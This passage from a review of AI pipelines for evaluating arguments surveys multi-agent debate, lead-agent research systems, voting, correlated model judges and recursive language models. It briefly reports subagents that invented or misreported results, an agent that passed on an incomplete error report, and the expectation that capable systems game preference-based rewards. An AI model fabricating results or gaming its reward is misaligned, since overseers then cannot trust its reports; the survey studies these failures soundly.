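In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Ought expected its operations to be minimal for the next few years. ICE and the tutorial are still available on Ought's GitHub page.

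Elicit has grown considerably since the split, when it reported over 200,000 users a month. The company now advertises that over 5 million researchers trust it. It has added an agent that gathers evidence and writes reports that cite sources for individual sentences. Readers can use a citation to check a sentence against its source, but they would need something like an ICE trace to see why the agent left out another study. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of such tools, concludes that Elicit's accuracy at extracting data varies by field and that people should verify the results.

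The company retains some of Ought's interest in process. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) write in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* that much research expertise lies in knowing which sources to check, what to ask and which evidence to prioritize, and that teams should be able to reuse that expertise.

The first evidence went against the forecast. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) found that a reward model trained on feedback about individual steps was much more reliable on mathematics problems than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. The steps were also parts of one continuous solution rather than separate model calls.

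The forecast has since held up fairly well for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek, for example, trained its reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming, and the model learned to break problems up within its chain of thought. Conceptual questions have no correct final answers to reward. Developers can still reward answers that people or model judges prefer, but Ought expected capable systems to game that sort of measure.

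## Pipelines of several model instances (2023–2026)

Ought's pipelines followed steps that its staff had written and debugged by hand. From 2023, researchers increasingly ran several instances of a model, each with its own context window, and let them exchange messages. They usually call the instances agents and the whole program a multi-agent system. Some of these systems split a task into parts, while others give every instance the whole question and compare the answers.

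### Instances that read each other's answers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several model instances answer the same question separately. A program then showed each instance the others' answers and asked for an updated response, for one or more rounds. The instances had no assigned sides and no judge, unlike the two experts in the debates safety researchers have proposed for oversight.

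In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance first answered that there were 225 gems in total, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first instance corrected the number of rubies to 140 but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it answered 595.

The main tests used ChatGPT, with three instances and two rounds, on problems with known answers.

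| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One instance that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of three instances | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three instances | 81.8% | 85.0% |

The margins of error are mostly around four points, so the lead over voting is convincing for arithmetic but not for school mathematics. Sometimes all the instances started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, which a vote over their first answers cannot do.

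However, the vote was at a disadvantage because it counted only three responses, while three instances that answer and then revise produce at least six. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) gave voting as many responses as debate, and voting did significantly better. On this view, debate is mostly a form of voting in which a model counts the votes.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers an explanation. If pₜ is the chance that an instance is right after round t, then on average

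E[pₜ | everything said up to round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁.

A sequence like this is called a martingale. The instances change each other's answers, but as much towards wrong answers as towards right ones. In a test with a small open model, average accuracy on common-sense questions rose only from 82.3% to 83.4% over five rounds. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is worse than the martingale account predicts.

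One likely reason is that the instances agree with each other too easily. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them slower to agree led to longer debates and better answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that more rounds of discussion before a vote lowered accuracy, even on a dataset where debate had corrected some errors made by single instances.

Letting an instance revise its own answer alone can work better than debate. In the most extreme case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model got 24.7% of hard arithmetic problems right in a single pass, 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after correcting itself in isolation. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens. Debate did better in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), where it slightly beat voting on average, but its wins and losses largely cancelled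 out.

These tests all have answer keys. If three instances discuss Mill's proof and end up with the same reading of "desirable", their agreement could come from a good argument or from agreeableness, and the final answers alone won't show which.

### A lead agent and its workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that splits the task among several agents. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then starts several subagents, which search for information in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether to start more subagents, and a separate agent adds citations to the finished report.

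In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't see each other's tasks, so they couldn't notice the overlap. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear boundaries.

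On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task is very well suited to splitting, because each company can be looked up separately and the answers only need to be combined into one list.

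The single agent had less compute than the multi-agent system. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. That can still be a good reason to use a multi-agent system, since a single agent would eventually fill its context window.

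Research reports rarely have a single correct answer, so Anthropic had a language model score them. The rubric covers whether claims match their sources, whether citations are correct, how complete the report is, how good its sources are and how efficiently the agent used its tools. It has no criterion for the quality of the report's reasoning. Human testers found that early agents tended to choose content farms over academic papers, which the automatic evaluation had missed.

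Anthropic advises against multi-agent systems when all the agents need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on each other. Analyzing a philosophical argument often meets these conditions, as with Mill's two uses of "happiness".

### When the single agent gets the same compute

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from splitting. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that the agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The system produces M from C, so M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

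I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela expect splitting to become competitive when a model uses a long or noisy context badly, as Xu and colleagues had found with long documents. The theorem is also limited because its inequality covers information but not the difficulty of reasoning. The statement of a hard mathematics problem determines the answer, so C contains all the information needed, but a model may still be unable to work out the answer in one pass.

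To test the prediction, they gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The questions required several facts and had known answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent got 39.0% right on average across the models and two benchmarks. Debate got 38.0%, a chain of workers doing one step each got 37.6%, and workers doing subtasks in parallel got 34.2%. At larger budgets, the single agent was also the best system or statistically tied with it. It lost only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

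The match in reasoning was imperfect for Google's Gemini models, because a single call tended to show much less reasoning than its budget allowed, while several calls together showed more. Asking the single agent to list ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering often raised its accuracy. So part of the apparent advantage of using several agents may come from getting the model to think longer.

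Results are more mixed for tasks that involve acting and looking things up. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations across six benchmarks with checkable outcomes, using the same tools and prompts and a similar total number of steps. On financial analysis, a coordinator with workers scored 0.631, about 81% higher than the single agent's 0.349. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent design did worse than the single agent's 0.568, and agents working independently scored only 0.170.

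The planning tasks show how splitting a task can create extra work. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The multi-agent system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages. In the finance tasks, by contrast, separate agents could search different kinds of sources at the same time, while a single agent searched them one by one and in less depth.

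Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. Like Jia and Mu's measure of difficulty, it also can't be applied without an answer key.

They also report that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these numbers estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

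### The arithmetic of voting

Small error rates add up over many steps, as in Ought's claim trees. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 are right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Voting can fix this. Suppose three calls carry out each step and a program takes the majority answer. If the calls err independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is

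0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997,

and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises to about 97%. But if the three calls always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add nothing.

| Method for each step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| One call | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of each call's errors common to all | 60% |
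| Majority of three, all errors common to all | 37% |

In the third row, every voter gets the same 0.5% of steps wrong. Adding voters hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise the chance of success to only 61%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models working in a single pass usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

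Each call in their system made one move. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The program kept sampling answers for a step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

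With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the calculated chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains are feasible.

The real run made no errors. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The program also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from calls that had gone wrong. This had less effect on the average error rate than on the few steps where several calls went wrong together, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

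Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They supplied a very long plan and tested whether models could carry it out. They distinguish this kind of execution from insight, which includes finding the strategy. The method also requires that, at each step, the right answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely.

This voting method would be hard to apply to Mill's proof, even setting aside the question of the plan. The program counts two votes as agreeing only if they name exactly the same move. Two calls that find the same flaw in an argument will word it differently, so another call is needed to check whether the two answers match. That is sometimes hard to tell, since "Mill confuses facts with values" and "Mill misreads the suffix '-able'" may or may not be the same objection. Also, if the most common reading of a passage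 is mistaken, adding votes makes that reading more certain to win.

### Do model judges err independently?

A vote among several models can improve on a single judge only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is about the smallest judgment needed to evaluate an argument. The answer that 100 people gave most often counted as correct.

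If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, no number of additional judges would bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once.

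The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People who labelled the same items shared fewer errors than the models did.

Using models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labelling products for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

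What counts as an error in Kohli's main test is somewhat uncertain, because people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. When nine models agree on a different answer from the majority of 100 annotators, the majority could be wrong. The formula also requires knowing which verdicts are mistaken, so for philosophical arguments researchers can measure how often judges agree but not how often they are wrong about the same argument.

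Model judges are probably no more independent about Mill than about pairs of everyday sentences. They have presumably all trained on much of the same commentary, which often repeats the complaint about "visible" and "desirable", so nine votes for that complaint might mostly reflect how often critics have made it. Human philosophers also learn from the same textbooks, but one can ask them for their reasons and seek out people from different traditions.

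### How multi-agent systems fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. A model then used these categories to label the full set.

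About 44% of the failures that the model found were system design problems, such as repeating steps or not recognizing that the task was finished. Another 32% arose between or within agents during the work, and the remaining 24% were failures to check the result properly. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The study has no single-agent baseline, so it doesn't show whether a single agent would have failed less.

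In one record, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The second agent had read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong, so the supervisor never learned what to change. Ought's judges were also misled by missing context, but the rules of that experiment kept the information from them, whereas this agent could have passed it on.

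Pipelines often checked their output for the wrong things. One system wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but never tested whether it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check that the program met the user's overall goal raised the success rate on programming tasks by 15.6%.

A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for the same failure because the causes often interact. In the login example, the second agent left out a fact and the supervisor didn't ask for it, so either agent could have prevented the failure.

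### Two unpublished research questions

Most of these systems worked on tasks with checkable answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle questions where someone has to judge the quality of the work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

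One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for experiments. It could search the web, run code and delegate work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form.

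The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught every case because it had instructions to double-check their work.

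The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on changes in data got a 1. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow. However, they thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped hypotheses when the first results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a 'proof by example' fallacy", since the failure of a few methods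 doesn't show that every method fails.

Lack of resources does not explain this, since both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls. They could also have started subagents that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Isolating workers from one another might have helped by keeping one discouraging result from shaping all the later work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared. But two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The models date from mid-2026, and Anthropic's strongest model was not available for the test. The study also did not compare the system with a single agent without subagents, so we can't tell whether delegation helped or hurt. Machine learning research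 is also only partly like philosophy, because an experiment can refute a hypothesis.

The closest parallel to evaluating arguments is what happened to the reviews. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the refereeing subagent never recommended acceptance, although its usual verdict of "Weak Reject" was milder than the experts'. It even found the flaw that Nguyen considered most serious, noting that negative results for six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general conclusion. (Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.)

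But the reviews listed this flaw among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. It answered fundamental criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to run a new experiment or change its approach. The human reviewers raised many of the same points but made clear which ones were serious enough to reject the paper.

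## Models that write their own decomposition (2025–2026)

The lead agents in these systems describe each subtask in words, so they can assign only as many as they have room to write down. In a recursive language model, the lead model instead writes a program that can call a model on thousands of pieces of text in a loop. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed the method in *Recursive Language Models* (December 2025, revised May 2026) so that models could handle texts far longer than a context window and lose less accuracy on long texts that do fit.

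### How the program runs

Suppose a file contains 5,000 short questions, and a user wants to know how many of them ask for a place. In a single pass, the model would receive the whole file. A recursive language model proceeds differently:

1. A program loads the file into a variable in a Python session and adds a function that calls a language model on any text.
2. The lead model receives a short description of the file, such as its length and first few lines, but not the file itself.
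3. The lead model writes code, for example to print 20 lines from the middle and see how they are laid out.
4. The program runs the code and shows the lead model a shortened version of whatever it printed.
5. The lead model writes more code. It might cut the file into batches of 100 questions, call a model to label each batch, store the labels and count the places.
6. This continues until the code puts an answer in a variable called Final, which the program returns to the user.

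The program shortens the printout, so the lead model can't read the whole file by printing it and has to work with variables and further calls instead. The code can also assemble an answer longer than the model could write in one call.

A setting called recursion depth limits how deeply model calls can nest. At depth 0, the lead model can write code but can't call a model on the pieces. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls. At depth 2 or 3, the model it calls can also write code and make calls.

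OpenAI's book summarizer split every book by the same rule and gave every worker the same kind of task, and its upper levels received only summaries. A recursive language model looks at the text before choosing how to split it and what to ask about each part, and it can return to the original wording at any time. It could collect every sentence of *Utilitarianism* that contains the word "happiness" with one line of code, but a model call would still have to read those sentences together to judge whether the word's meaning shifts.

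### Results for GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the lead model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls it makes, and tested this setup on four benchmarks with answer keys. In OOLONG, the model must sort nearly every line of a long list of questions by the kind of answer each requires, then report something about the totals, such as which of two kinds is more common. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must list all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model lists.

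The other two benchmarks mostly test the ability to find information. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code files, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
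| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

The single pass is a fair baseline only in the last two columns, because some or all of the texts in the first two were too long for GPT-5's context window.

On OOLONG, the gain from 44 to 56 depends on calling a model on the pieces, since GPT-5 did worse than a single pass when it could only write code. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9. A single pass on OOLONG-Pairs has to write out a very long list of pairs, so GPT-5 may be able to tell whether a given pair qualifies despite scoring 0.1.

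Deeper recursion clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs. The rise from 56 to 58 on OOLONG amounts to one task out of 50, and on CodeQA the score at depth 3 fell back to its depth-0 level. OpenCode, a coding agent not designed for this purpose, did better than every recursive version on BrowseComp-Plus once the text was in a file it could search, but it failed almost completely on OOLONG-Pairs.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder, often scored lower at greater depth. Its CodeQA score fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 32 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depth the models it called made the same errors.

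Recursion also costs more on average. An OOLONG task cost 14 cents in a single pass and 43 cents at depth 1, partly because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

### When the model chooses a bad split

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems that are hard because they require long reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% in a single pass and 50.6% as a recursive model. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science.

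When the researchers then added hints on how to decompose the problems, scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science and 65.6% overall. In two of the five subjects, the model did worse than a single pass when it had to find the decomposition itself, and better when people told it how. People know what a useful hint looks like for a mathematics problem, but a hint about which subquestions to ask about Mill's proof would already favour one reading of the argument.

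Training can make a model better at writing its own decomposition. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder improved its scores as a recursive model by a median of 28% on tasks from other domains. But the method requires an answer key, because runs that scored zero were discarded before training.

### Is recursion responsible for the gains?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated some of these tests in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). GPT-5 did better without calls to other models on two of three benchmarks, scoring 65.2 instead of 59.5 on CodeQA and 89.7 instead of 86.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG, the calls raised the score only from 50.5 to 53.0, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 36 to 56 on the same 50 tasks. With so few tasks, a score near 50 has a standard error of about seven points, so neither estimate of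 the gain is very precise.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from letting the model explore the text with code. In their own method, the model writes eight programs for the same question, and the method selects the most common answer. It then picks one of the programs that gave that answer, based on stated confidence and the length of the reasoning. Those programs share an answer by definition, so this last step should matter only in a tie. The method scored 60.7 on OOLONG without any calls to other models. It takes about as long as one recursive run because the programs run in parallel, but it uses more computation.

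Two of their other findings matter more for evaluating arguments. Recursive models often did worse than a single pass on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, and recursion helped less with questions about documents and past dialogues than with questions about code or structured data. Answering a question about a dialogue often requires combining evidence from throughout it, while the answer to a question about code tends to be in a few places that a program can find.

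It's also unclear how much the model gains from writing the program itself. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replaced the model's code with fixed plans. The model picks the type of task from a menu and answers questions about small pieces, while tested code does all the cutting and combining. Across nine models and four tasks with known answers, the fixed plans won 29 of 36 comparisons with ordinary recursive models, but only 6 of the 12 with the strongest models. Strong models sometimes found a better split than the fixed plan, for instance by cutting a program into its functions rather than equal chunks.

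Three of the paper's four single-pass scores for Qwen3-235B match, to the decimal, the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-5, so they may not be new measurements.

### A reproduction with two other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran recursive models with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tests were OOLONG and a simple search for one number hidden in a long text.

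| Method | OOLONG: DeepSeek | OOLONG: Kimi | Hidden number: DeepSeek | Hidden number: Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.0 | 86.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth 1 | 42.1 | 60.0 | 85 | 90 |
| Depth 2 | 33.7 | 55.0 | 70 | 90 |

Some of DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42 may come from presenting its answers correctly. In the single pass, the model had found answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form that the scoring program required.

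Format also explains some of the losses. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer, and the scoring program counted this as wrong. In a more serious failure, DeepSeek was asked at depth 2 for the "magic numbers" in a text and listed those of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. The average time for this task rose from 3.6 seconds in a single pass to 344.5 seconds.

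Each score comes from one run on 20 items. Kimi's fall from 86.6 to 60.0 is about five items and probably a real effect, but its further fall to 55.0 is only one item. The OOLONG texts had at most about 65,000 tokens, half the length in the original test, and Alizadeh and colleagues also found that recursion often hurts at such lengths. The instructions may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues had found that a prompt written for GPT-5 led Qwen3-Coder to make too many calls.

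### What recursion adds in theory

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a simpler system in which a model can pause, start a fresh context for a subproblem and receive only its answer. The fresh context can do the same. Paused contexts stay outside the context window.

A logic puzzle with 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible assignments. A model that writes every attempt into one chain of thought would soon run out of context. With recursion, a call needs only the puzzle and the choices made so far. It sets one more variable and passes the rest to another call. If that branch fails, the first call receives only "No", and the work behind it is discarded.

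More generally, suppose a context has room for S tokens, enough to hold the problem. A single chain of thought can carry out computations of roughly S to S² steps. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion can carry out any computation whose number of steps is at most exponential in S. This requires very deep recursion. In their theory, recursion with a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than one context that the model keeps summarizing. The experiments with GPT-5 used at most three levels, so the theorem does not explain their results.

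The theorem also doesn't shorten the text a call must read, so a call that needs 100,000 tokens to answer its subproblem still needs a context window that can hold them. The theorem covers only problems that some algorithm can solve. These problems can always be decomposed, because each step of the algorithm can become a subproblem, though a model may fail to find a good decomposition. The theorem doesn't cover whether Mill's proof succeeds, because there is no agreed procedure for answering that question that could be divided into steps.

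In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to search for solutions to such puzzles recursively. It was right on 95% of medium puzzles and 64% of hard ones, while GPT-4o was right on 55% and 49%. GPT-4o had no special training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of recursion. A second experiment, on Go with a 4×4 board, used the same small model and training positions for every method. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version reproduced 38.5% of the correct search records, while the chain-of-thought version reproduced 1.0%.

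In the puzzle experiment, every call started with a fresh context but received the original puzzle along with its own subproblem.

### Subproblems that make sense alone

The later paper *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when it helps to hide the rest of the task from a model. Small models learned to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model saw all the steps so far, while the recursive model saw only its current subproblem.

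Both models ended up almost perfect on expressions like those in training. On records 1.5 to 2 times as long as any in training, the recursive model got 99.6% right and the other model 14.2%. A model that sees everything can learn shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to equal the answer in the training examples, but the recursive model can't copy numbers that are hidden from it.

The argument depends on an assumption about the subproblems. Let x be the full text, Π(x) the part that a worker sees, and f(x) the correct answer to the subproblem. Hiding the rest is safe if some rule g gives the correct answer from the visible part alone:

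f(x) = g(Π(x)).

Arithmetic satisfies this, because the square of 4 is the same whatever the larger expression, but the objection to utilitarianism about infinite happiness does not. The correct rating of that objection depends on whether the proposer restricted the theory to finite cases. A worker who sees only the objection gets the same Π(x) either way, so no rule g can be right in both cases.

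The lead model could add the restriction to the worker's text, but it would first have to notice that the restriction matters to this objection. Noticing this is a large part of evaluating the objection.

### Counting labels and weighing reasons

OOLONG meets the assumption almost perfectly. A worker can usually tell from one line what kind of answer a question asks for, and the total for a label c is a plain sum over the n lines:

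N(c) = [line 1 has label c] + … + [line n has label c],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The order doesn't matter, and one wrong label changes a total by at most one. Even the pairs task reduces to labels. In the fixed plans of Roy and colleagues, workers label the entries and ordinary code then forms the pairs.

Reasons can't always be added up like this. For example, an essay might argue that a library should return a manuscript to a family. One paragraph says that soldiers stole it from the grandfather, and another mentions that he later accepted full payment for it. A worker given only the first paragraph will rate the theft as a strong reason, while a worker given only the second may miss the payment's relevance. Adding their ratings gives the wrong result, because the payment matters mainly by weakening the theft as a reason.

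Checking every pair of statements would catch this case, but it can miss cases that depend on three statements. Suppose a footnote adds that (C) the grandfather signed the receipt under threat. Then B no longer weakens A, and a worker comparing only A and B gets it wrong. An essay with 20 relevant statements has 190 pairs but over a million combinations, and nothing in the essay's format indicates which ones matter. Xu and colleagues tried to handle dependence between pieces of a text by letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens, and found mixed and mostly marginal benefits. The overlap wouldn't help here if the footnote is at the end of the essay.

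The composition step is harder too. Roy and colleagues give a lower bound for the accuracy of a fixed plan. If each of m leaf tasks is right with probability p, independently of the others, and each of d levels of combining preserves a correct result with probability q, the plan is right with probability at least

pᵐ × qᵈ.

When code adds up labels, q is 1. Letting a small model combine them instead lowered the score on OOLONG from 48.3 to 43.6. Code cannot weigh the reasons about the manuscript, so a model or a person has to do it. Nobody can measure q there without an agreed correct verdict.

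A pipeline could give the last call all the reasons in their original wording. For an essay of a few pages, this is nearly the same as a single pass, and the essay would have fit in the context window from the start.

An arXiv search found no study that uses recursive language models to evaluate essays, philosophical arguments or peer reviews. These models might be more useful for a whole literature than for a single essay. A few hundred papers on free will don't fit into one call, but workers could find every passage that replies to a given argument and label the premise it attacks. People could check most of these labels against the papers. A single call could then read the best replies in full and weigh them.

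Newer systems also make it easier to recover missing context. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a recursive agent for longer projects, the lead model can ask a subagent follow-up questions after it has reported back. For example, it could ask a subagent that read a paper whether the paper's claim is restricted to finite cases, but the lead model has to generate that question itself.

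## Reconstructing an argument and checking its steps (2020–2026)

A pipeline that evaluates arguments can take its subtasks from critical thinking courses, which teach students to find the conclusion and the reasons for it, supply unstated premises, put the sentences into logical form and test whether the conclusion follows. Philosophers call the result a reconstruction of the argument. A computer can check some of these steps, so a pipeline can have verifiable leaf tasks even when the argument is about a conceptual question.

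### One short argument

Betz and Richardson (2021) use a two-sentence passage as an example in *DeepA2*. The first sentence claims that it is unethical to destroy human embryos. The second gives the basic argument that it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings.

The conclusion and the reason are easy to find here. But the reason doesn't mention embryos, so a premise is missing, most obviously that a human embryo is an innocent human being. If F stands for "is an innocent human being", G for "must not be killed" and H for "is a human embryo", the argument is:

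1. Everything that is F is G.
2. Everything that is H is F.
3. Therefore, everything that is H is G.

The argument is valid, which means the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A theorem prover, a program that tests formulas like these, can confirm this.

But the passage was about *destroying* embryos, while the formal conclusion is about *killing* them, and the word "intentionally" has disappeared. A more literal worker would have used another letter for "must not be destroyed", and the theorem prover would have rejected the argument. Someone would then have to return to the passage and decide whether "destroy" means "kill" or the author also assumes that destroying an embryo is killing it. The last step can therefore change the result of the first, which is impossible in a pipeline that only passes results forward.

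A rival reconstruction fills the gap with the premise that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing an embryo. Together with the stated reason, this also yields the conclusion, and Betz and Richardson treat both versions as legitimate. The rival version doesn't commit the author to a view about what embryos are, as the first does, but it leaves unclear why a rule about human beings should cover embryos. A reconstruction should be a good argument and fit the text, and these aims often conflict.

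### Rereading the passage with a draft in hand

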